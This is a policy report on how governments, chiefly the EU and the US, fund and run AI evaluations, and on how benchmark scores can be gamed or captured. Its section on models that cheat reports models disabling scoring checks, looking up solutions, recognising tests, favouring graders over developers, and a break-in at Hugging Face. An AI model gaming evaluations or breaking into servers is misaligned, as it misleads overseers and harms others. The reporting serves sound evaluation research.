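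The first lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), by its staff, lists SecureBio and SaferAI as FAR.AI's partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI expects to work with the AI Office for three years. It will also attack models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

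SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for topics those tests don't cover well. It will also measure how well human experts perform on the tests. SecureBio (2026) mentions an earlier contract with CAISI, so the EU and the United States rely partly on the same specialists.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, and it will design a "technical compliance toolkit" and evaluations to support enforcement of the Act. Sociotechnical risks are harder to score than virology because people disagree about both what counts as unfair treatment and how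 often it occurs.

The sixth lot is the closest European counterpart to Inspect. The Commission is buying software, support for cloud computing and a method for running different benchmarks, especially complicated ones in which an agent uses tools. Britain released Inspect publicly, hoping others would build on it, whereas the European notice describes a tool for the Commission's own evaluations. Developers could adopt that tool only if the Commission released it, or at least its formats.

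The winners' announcements describe planned work, and outsiders may never see the most important products because the new tests are private. The sociotechnical team first met about seven months before the Commission gained its powers, and none of the contractors could have built and checked a full set of tests by then.

### Testing tractors and chatbots

The EU spends far more on testing products that use AI than on testing general-purpose models. In 2023 it launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, networks of sites where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions. They cover farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. Their combined budget, shared between the EU and national funders, is more than €220 million over five years, about 24 times the AI Office's tender.

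The facilities need more money partly because they provide physical sites and equipment. A company with a weeding robot may need a field, a range of crops and someone who can judge whether it pulled up the right plants. Evaluators of a chatbot mainly need computers, good questions and access to the model. The aims also differ, since a farmer wants to know whether one machine works, while the AI Office wants to know what millions of people could do with a model in ways its developer may not have planned.

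Companies use the facilities voluntarily, usually before they sell a product, and receive help rather than a verdict. This makes the facilities useful to small firms without their own test sites. But they give governments little influence over the largest model developers, which do not need a test field to train a language model.

Union Testing Facilities are for regulators, who could use them to show that a product breaks the Act. The similarly named experimentation facilities help makers comply with it. A European Commission call for proposals, open from February to May 2024, sought a pilot that would produce tested procedures and tools, along with training for the authorities that check products after they go on sale.

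The EU is also planning a testing platform for cybersecurity. Its security agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre aimed to set it up in the last quarter of 2026. Hospitals or energy companies could use it to test how well an AI model repairs flaws or detects an attack on a simulated network. Participants pay their own costs and arrange their own access to the models. The platform is for people who want to use AI in cyber defence, and the Commission has kept it separate from tests of whether models comply with the AI Act.

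Article 15 of the Act covers benchmarks, but it too is about products. The Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring how accurate and robust high-risk systems are. This is much weaker than requiring a benchmark, and the postponement of the high-risk rules makes using one less urgent for companies.

France has one of the bodies this article refers to. Its national measurement laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, tests AI systems as well as many other products. In early 2025 the government brought the laboratory together with the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a team of digital regulation experts to form INESIA, France's AI evaluation and security institute. Like China's AI safety association, INESIA is a network of existing organisations. It gives France expertise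 in both measurement and security, but under the AI Act the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, not national institutes.

### Can the law make a test matter?

Providers have to evaluate their models but can usually choose the tests, so the Commission needs other ways to make its contractors' tools influential. The report template is a promising one. If AI Office staff judged Model Reports against a published template, companies would save time by answering its questions, and they would need to run tests that produced the answers. Public benchmarks that the Office adopts could also spread, because a provider that knew the Office used the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, would want to know its model's score before officials did.

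The private tests can't spread this way, because outsiders can't run them. They would influence developers through the chance of an inspection, like the unpublished questions that Chinese officials ask. But in China a developer has to satisfy the regulator before it can launch, while in Europe it might decide that it will probably never be evaluated.

The AI Office's ability to run a convincing test matters as much as the size of the penalty, because it affects how likely a company's managers think a fine is. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. If its managers think there is a 1% chance of such a fine, the expected cost is €6 million, and at 10% it is €60 million. Managers who cared only about fines would spend up to the expected cost to avoid one. A real company would also worry about losing access to the European market.

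Even a serious threat might lead a company to improve its paperwork more than its model. Providers must evaluate their models properly and reduce the risks, but there is no pass mark like the Chinese standard's limit on refusals. A provider could respond by training the model differently, adding a filter, or writing a better explanation of why its existing safeguards are enough. Any of these might satisfy a regulator that relied on documents, which is a good reason for the Office to test some models itself.

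Its capacity to do that is modest. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, where most have technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports this in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen was replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the skills to enforce its rules.

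The tender adds about €3 million a year across six subjects. The first lot provides €600,000 a year for six organisations. If one specialist costs €150,000 a year, that pays for four people, before any laboratory work or payments to volunteers. This could fund a good set of questions and regular briefings, but it could hardly pay for large uplift studies on every leading model.

A test with a small budget can still be influential. TREC cost its funders only about $1.5 million a year and changed how researchers worked on search. But researchers came to TREC because they wanted its data, whereas a provider facing a fine has a strong incentive to hire experts to find flaws in the Commission's test. The Commission needs results that can withstand those challenges, and they cost more to produce than results that only need to be useful.

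Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that governments lacked money and talent. He was speaking mainly about member states, most of which he called "almost broke", and said technical staff were leaving for better-paid jobs in industry. The AI Office recruits from the same pool.

The Commission seems to accept that it needs more. It plans a call for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity must cover cybersecurity and would also inform the EU about other risks, such as those from biotechnology. Providers could use it when they need an outside evaluator under the Code, and its findings would support the AI Office. It would not certify that a model complies with the Act. If developers used it, Europe would gain a tester with regular experience of new models, but the tester would depend partly on developers choosing it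 over American and British rivals.

Developers have objected to the Code more than to the contracted tests. While experts were drafting the Code in 2025, large American technology companies called it "regulatory overreach" that would "stifle innovation", according to an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. The campaigners replied that developers had privileged access through workshops of their own, while about 350 other organisations had fewer chances to take part. The Commission said everyone had an equal opportunity.

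The Commission defends outside evaluation on the grounds that other risky industries already use it and that the requirements are proportionate to what a model can do. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of overreach, since the rules on systemic risk apply only to the most capable models. It is less helpful to a company that wants to know exactly what it must do to comply with the Act, which Zenner himself called "vague". A provider that picks its own tests avoids being held to a bad official benchmark, but it can't be sure that the AI Office will accept its choices.

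## Whether tests stay valid once developers optimise for them

The European Commission, NIST and the NSA all keep test questions away from developers, mainly to prevent contamination. But a score can also be misleading because of what the developer submits, how it trains the model, or what the model does during the test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much with these problems.

Take a government test of 100 hacking challenges:

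| Failure | How it could happen | Do secret questions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data include the challenges or their solutions | Mostly |
| Picking the best of many attempts | The developer submits 27 versions and publishes the highest score | No |
| Training for the format | The developer trains on thousands of similar challenges, and the model gets better at these but not at attacking real systems | Only partly |
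| Cheating on the test, or recognising it | The model gets the flag without solving the challenge, or behaves differently because it has noticed the test | No |

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which would get half of all possible questions right. The government tests them on 1,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 3.2 points, too high. The developer can then publish a score of 53.2% for a model that would get 50% on new questions, without cheating or seeing any of the test questions.

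The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of three versions gains 1.3 points, and it takes about 270 versions to gain 4.5.

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions. If the 1,000 questions happen to be easy, every version's score goes up, which doesn't help any of them pull ahead. Luck can separate two versions only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' results on the same question, the best of 27 gains about

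2.0 × 1.6 × √(1 − ρ) points.

When any two versions are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, ρ is 0.8 and the gain falls to 1.4 points.

Real models often get the same test items right and wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Versions of a single language model probably agree even more.

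### Meta's 27 versions

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

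To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from ordinary noise.

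The two sides disagree much more about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. Its technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best version.

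The number of votes probably explains some of the disagreement. The identical copies had confidence intervals of roughly plus or minus 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 21 points by luck. More votes would shrink the standard error and make LMArena's figure plausible.

A lucky score on Chatbot Arena also fades after a model's release, because people keep voting on its answers to new questions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A government test with a fixed set of questions lacks this correction unless somebody writes new questions.

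In the same study, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. It is still a good example of training that mainly helps a model on one kind of test. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the training experiment doesn't depend on anything Cohere learned as a competitor.

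### Learning from the scores

A developer can gain far more by using each score to design its next submission. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) reports an observation by the computer scientists Blum and Hardt that a competitor can climb a leaderboard using only the leaderboard's feedback.

Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a developer submits 100 models whose answers were each picked at random and then fixed. Each model gets about 500 right, give or take 16. When a model scores below 500, the developer reverses all its answers, which raises its score above 500. The developer then builds a final model that takes a majority vote of the 100. Each of the 100 is now right slightly more than half the time on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final model scores about 60%. With 400 random models it would score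 about 69%. On new questions it would score about 50%, because its answers to those are still random.

Just publishing the best of the random models would give a score of about 54% with 100 of them and 55% with 400.

The difference reflects two general results from Mania and colleagues. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of models submitted. If the developer chooses all k models before seeing any scores, the largest error among those scores is roughly √(log k/n). If it chooses each model in light of earlier scores, the error can be as large as roughly √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by only 1.4 and the second by 10. A tester can therefore accept many submissions from developers who don't react to their scores, but possibly very few from developers who do.

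This is a worst case, far from what has happened in ordinary research. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers had reported hundreds of results on a single ImageNet test set of 50,000 images, and had probably run thousands more tests without reporting them. When other researchers collected new images by the same method, the best models still did well. One likely reason is that the models are similar. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the previous best result and ignore the rest, so the scores reveal little about the hidden questions.

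Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this second protection can fail when a test reports several scores. With a single score, developers learn something only when a model sets a new record. But if a test scores coding, reasoning and safety separately, many more models will be the best under some weighting of those scores, and each one reveals a little more about the hidden questions. In the worst case, the number of questions the tester needs grows exponentially with the number of separate scores, until it reaches the order of √k.

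They also tried an attack on archived results from four language model benchmarks. They took two models and created thousands of combinations, each of which randomly assigned every question to one model or the other. They then used the reported scores to build a final combination by majority vote. When the benchmark reported detailed scores for any combination that no earlier entry had matched on every score, the final combination wrongly came first in 95% of trials. When the benchmark reported only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. The final combination never came first on questions that the attack had not used.

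No government would accept the 32,768 submissions that Allouah and Duchi used on three of the benchmarks, and they don't claim that ordinary developers run into this problem. But governments do want detailed results. The Commission needs separate results for biology, hacking and manipulation, because a good average could hide a dangerous weakness. That detail could also make an official test lose its validity sooner.

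### GLM-5.2 on a test nobody had seen

One way to look for overfitting is to compare a model's score on a public test with its score on a private one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows this comparison for programming. The public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bugs in popular open-source software. In the private one, CAISI's PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

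Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding at its release, but significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini scores below come from CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
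|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 is 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 18 points behind on the private one. The 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance. GLM-5.2's PortBench score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and if Opus 4.6's is about 4, the gap is about three times its own standard error.

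The difference between a model's two scores can't be a clean measure of contamination, because PortBench seems to measure a somewhat different skill from SWE-bench Verified. Z.ai's training data could have contained the public bugs and their fixes, or Z.ai could have trained heavily on similar tasks. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores, so smaller or cheaper models may simply be worse at long rewriting jobs than at fixing single bugs. There are also grounds for suspecting Anthropic, since Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 8 points on the public test and by only 1 on the private one. GPT-5.5 is behind Opus 4.8 on one test and far ahead on the other.

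The test set-up could also affect scores. CAISI ran every model with the same agent software and capped how much text each could process, which may hurt a model that needs longer to reach an answer. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and PortBench scores could be just as sensitive. CAISI did take care to be fair, using Z.ai's recommended settings and reproducing two of the company's published results to check that the model was working properly. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

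CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never received the PortBench tasks. But it tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and could not easily have avoided sending the tasks out to do so. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic kept or used them, but as long as CAISI tests closed models this way, it depends on others to keep the benchmark private.

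The PortBench result is good evidence against Z.ai's claim but weak evidence of contamination. A better test for contamination would compare GLM-5.2's results on the old bugs with its results on similar bugs fixed after its release.

The assessment makes a similar comparison for hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. Against CAISI's adaptive automated attacker, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. A company that saw only the results for the known attacks might think GLM-5.2 was immune to hijacking.

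### Models that cheat

Models sometimes undermine a test by cheating on it. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old test records for cheating and published the results in late 2025. They count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. This includes cases where the model broke no explicit rule or could not have known better, because the score is still wrong.

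They found two main kinds of cheating. Some models obtained the answer, for example by looking up a published solution online. This can happen even if the solution appeared after the model finished training, so using a recent test doesn't prevent it. Other models satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by disabling the check that their code was supposed to pass.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman give minimum rates of 0.1% to 0.3% of test runs for each kind of cheating on two public benchmarks and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of a third. Keeping some tasks private didn't prevent cheating on the internal version, because the models found faults in the scoring, which they could do without having seen the tasks before. CAISI adds that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

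Even a small amount of cheating can affect a close ranking, since it penalises the models that do the task as intended. In some tests the effect is large. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. It also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tasks, so any success had to be cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

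Optimising for test scores can make this worse, because training rewards whatever earns a high score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* relays OpenAI's account of the training behind the model involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face. By that account, complex cheating became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced it.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre had too many test records for people to read, so it built a system on Inspect in which language models search them for known tricks. People then checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing on standard rules for each benchmark, such as whether models may use the internet. A government that owns a widely used framework is well placed to set such rules.

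Reading the records helps less when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, since it may then do nothing suspicious. Apollo Research argues that developers should let outsiders examine versions from partway through training, because scheming could appear during training but no longer be visible in the final version. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version chose what the grader wanted over what the developer wanted 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. A government tester that receives only the finished model would miss that change.

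### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in public scrutiny | Cost in influence on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep questions secret | Outsiders can't find faulty questions | Engineers can't see what the model got wrong |
| Replace questions regularly | Low, if the tester publishes the old ones | Scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Limit submissions | Low | Developers have fewer results to act on |
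| Hide both the model and the questions | Outsiders have to trust the hardware and whoever approved the code | Developers learn only what the evaluator agrees to tell them |

Keeping the test data secret is the cheapest of these protections, but developers can still learn from their scores. A tester can slow this down by revealing less about the scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how to check many submissions against the same hidden data without overfitting, for example by adding a little random noise to the scores. This is awkward for an official ranking, because a company that came second by half a point could reasonably blame the noise.

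Writing new questions for every submission would solve the problem completely, but it would be expensive. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) notes that the amount of data needed would then grow in proportion to the number of analyses, whereas with the better methods for reusing data it grows with the square root of that number. If experts charge £100 a question, a test of 1,000 questions costs £100,000, and new questions for each of 27 submissions would cost £2.7 million. Replacing the questions yearly is more realistic. The industry consortium MLCommons keeps reserve questions for its safety benchmark AILuminate so that it can rotate them.

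Limits on submissions cost almost nothing to impose, and they directly address the practice of testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues suggested that Chatbot Arena let each developer test at most three versions at once and that it publish every score permanently. Under the second rule, a developer that tested 27 versions couldn't hide the 26 worse results. But a developer that can test only once or twice a year can't use the test to guide its training. A government might hope to influence developers through that guidance, but the repeated feedback it requires also makes overfitting easier.

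### Hiding the model and the questions

An evaluator would normally need a closed model's weights to keep its test questions hidden from whoever hosts the model, and those weights are usually the developer's most valuable secret.

In March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement on this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software that lets organisations work together on data they can't show each other. They are looking for ways to run evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. CAISI named national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, so the work could eventually help with classified tests.

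OpenMined's software had its first serious trial in August, without CAISI. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Google and the evaluators first approved the code that would run there. The encrypted weights and questions went in only after the hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running that code and nothing else. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

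The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. According to MINT Research's summary of the technical report, they couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence about what was running. Encryption added less than 5% computing overhead, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, unlike the largest models. Still, this was a big advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AISI, which used the old public model GPT-2 and a sample of five questions.

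AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published Gemini's score, so Google got some feedback, but everyone else learned only that the method works. An enclave keeps the questions out of the training data, but it doesn't stop a developer from submitting 27 versions of a model, training on similar questions or building a model that cheats.

### Hidden questions in a simulated market

In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, three of the 13 benchmarks reflected customer satisfaction less accurately with hidden questions, because those questions measured something slightly different from the public ones.

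Each developer in the simulation has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agent work. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of the six, plus noise. Over 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, see their scores, and gradually work out what each benchmark rewards. In one version, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and only the customers follow simple rules. In the other, everyone does. Published scores influence which model customers choose, but their satisfaction depends on what the model can actually do for them.

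Dave and colleagues represent hidden questions by shifting the score's weights a little. In an invented example, a developer's model has a reasoning level of 70 and a knowledge level of 50. If the hidden questions move a tenth of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises by 0.1 × (70 − 50), or 2 points, even though neither the model nor its customers have changed.

All three benchmarks got worse in all ten runs with language models, whereas each got worse in only 40–70% of the control runs. In the rule-based version, at least 93% of the change came from the new weights and very little from developers building different models. The result is therefore mainly about how to write hidden questions, and it gives little evidence on whether secrecy changes developers' behaviour.

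Which benchmarks got worse also depended on the other benchmarks in the market. When the simulation began with a test of specialist expertise among its benchmarks, hidden questions no longer made the clinical and legal tests worse in the rule-based runs. Tests that other people publish could therefore make a government's test more or less valid. But the details are not robust, because four of the 13 results reversed when Dave and colleagues counted only the customers who care most about safety. They also modelled a market in which public rankings drive decisions, so their findings may not apply to a gate like China's or to defence procurement.

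### One official test or many private ones

Statistics give only limited support to critics' worry that everyone will overfit to the same official test. Suppose experts can write 10,000 questions in total and developers make 1,000 submissions. One big test then has a ratio of submissions to questions of 0.1. Ten private tests with 1,000 questions and 100 submissions each have the same ratio, so the worst-case error from developers learning from their scores is about the same for every test. For developers who don't react to their scores, the single test is about 2.6 times as precise because it has more questions. If every developer enters all ten small tests, each test receives 1,000 submissions and the ratio rises to 1.

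Private tests also make it easier for developers to publish results selectively. On the same assumptions as before, a developer that takes ten independent tests of 1,000 questions each and advertises only its best result gains about 2.4 points by luck. Buyers would struggle to notice this, because most of the benchmarks in developers' 2025 announcements appeared in only one company's announcements. Developers cannot select results this way on an official test if every result is published.

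The critics have a better case about training for a format. If sales or legal approval depends on one official test, every developer has a reason to train its models on similar questions, and China's filing standard openly encourages this. Ten private tests with different formats are harder to prepare for, especially if the developer doesn't know which one a customer will use.

No study has compared the two arrangements with real developers. A single official test probably makes overfitting worse if it keeps the same format for years and a lot of money depends on it. Using several official tests and publishing all the results would reduce the problem. Varying the format would also reduce it, but would make results somewhat harder to compare over time.

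A government could also measure the problem in its own test. It would set aside some questions at random when it writes the test, score every model on them, and keep those scores from developers until the end of the year. Suppose a model gets 60% on the 1,000 questions in use and 55% on 1,000 reserved ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a 5-point gap would be reasonable evidence that the developer had been learning the test. If the gap stayed close to zero for most models, contamination and learning from the scores would be minor problems. But the reserved questions would have the same format as the rest, so the government would still have to check whether the models had improved at the real task.

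## Who controls the tests, and whose interests they serve

Reserved questions and limits on submissions protect a test from the developers whose models are being tested, but they don't help if the people running the test want a particular result or depend on somebody who does.

Companies or the government of the day can capture a test. A developer whose models are tested, or a company that builds the test, may get questions, scoring rules or publicity that suit its business. The government may use the test to flatter a national company, embarrass a foreign one or hide bad news.

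### Contact, dependence and capture

Testers and developers have to talk, so meetings between them are weak evidence that developers have captured the testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the American review framework, as companies usually do when officials write rules about them. If officials changed a clause between drafts to help one of these companies and could give no technical reason for the change, that would be evidence of capture.

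A tester's dependence on a company or government is more worrying than mere contact because it gives the tester a motive for bias, but neither proves capture. Better evidence of company capture would be that a tester dropped questions after one developer complained but rejected similar complaints from that developer's rivals, or that a contractor's customers did unusually well on the contractor's secret questions. Better evidence of government capture would be that a minister held back a finished report, or that a threshold changed just before a favoured company's launch.

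An investigator can seldom detect manipulation of a test from the scores alone. Suppose two models would each score 50% on a test of 600 questions. Someone then replaces 60 of the questions with ones that the first model gets right 80% of the time and the second 40%. The first model now scores 53% and the second 49%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. To find the manipulation, the investigator would need drafts, emails or old versions of the questions.

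### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to companies and governments, released a 600-question benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and CAISI. US law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities to this kind of agreement but not pay the company, so Scale has to earn any return elsewhere.

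DualChem covers "dual-use" chemistry, in which the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone who wants to cause harm. Older safety benchmarks tend to use openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists wrote the questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

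Scale tested about 30 leading models. The typical model got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best models are clearly ahead of the typical one. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without AI and 48% with it. The second score is close to what a typical model gets alone, so the participants may have added little to the AI's answers.

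The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's seriousness also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

Scale has good reasons for the arrangement. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely used ones, and that the questions must stay hidden for the results to be trustworthy. Scale knew how to build a large test, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government experts also advised on the scope and how to categorise the questions.

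The arrangement could also create conflicts of interest. Scale sells expert-made data, so a developer that wanted a better score on DualChem could buy chemistry data from the company that wrote the test. That data could raise the developer's score even if Scale leaked no questions, because Scale's staff know the test's format and what the reviewers count as a good answer. Scale's owners also include Meta, which makes its own models and agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of the company.

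The third conflict could instead favor alarming results. Scale's customers in the AI industry might prefer reassuring ones, but its government business may grow faster if tests find that safeguards fall short, because such findings are a reason for more tests. Fenkell said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

There is no public evidence that any of this affected DualChem. The government's choice of subject also limited Scale's influence, because the company couldn't pick a field in which its customers' models looked good. But Scale still had a great deal of discretion over the 600 questions.

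CAISI could check for favouritism by paying another organisation to write a few hundred questions in the same categories. If models from Scale's customers scored ten points lower on the new questions, while other models scored about the same on both sets, CAISI would have reason to investigate. It could also ask Scale to disclose which developers buy its chemistry data and to keep staff who work with those developers away from the test.

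### Who designs a test and who can run it

Scale wrote most of the test and also ran the models, which affects how independent the government is. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run the test, repeat it and continue their work after the current project ends.

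The PAAI framework is named after its four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers authority over the test's design (what to test and how to score it) and over its infrastructure (computers, data, money and access to models). Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long they will be available and who can withdraw them. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the model. Independence depends largely on the other three.

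The two kinds of power give four possible arrangements:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Someone else controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator controls the design** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by resources | Dependent innovation: the evaluator designs tests it can't run or sustain alone |
| **Someone else controls the design** | Execution without design: the evaluator runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data, labour or some of the tasks |

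Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects. African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Only two projects were highly independent. Both were small, and a small test can evidently be independent without costing much. One was a Ugandan speech recognition study, which used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time. The other was a South African benchmark that ran on the team's own hardware and some rented computing, with volunteers labeling the data.

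Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project, but count free credits from an AI company as giving the evaluator partial control at most. That seems reasonable for a single project, though a team that hopes for a second grant may still want to please the foundation.

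Poverty doesn't fully explain which countries control the tests. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Canada, a rich country, has no documented record of running models in any of the three exercises either. It isn't clear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

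The division of work may have affected quality. In the agent exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could spot the mistakes but did not control the grader, and India was not a member of the network.

With DualChem, too, the government shares in the design and Scale runs the models. CAISI would depend much less on Scale if the agreement gave it a copy of the questions and scoring software, because it could then test the next generation of models without the company.

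PAAI is less useful for detecting government capture. A state institute with its own computers, staff and budget would look very independent in the table, even if a minister could call its director and ask them to delay a report.

### Access, credits, staff and contractors

A developer that controls access to a closed model can limit what an evaluator investigates. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to fix it. OpenAI discussed the training in its own report, but outsiders did not get to check its account.

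This is dependence rather than capture. The researchers did the investigation they had agreed to, and nothing suggests OpenAI changed their conclusions. But if every developer can rule out the most sensitive subject in advance, a series of honest reports could leave it unexamined.

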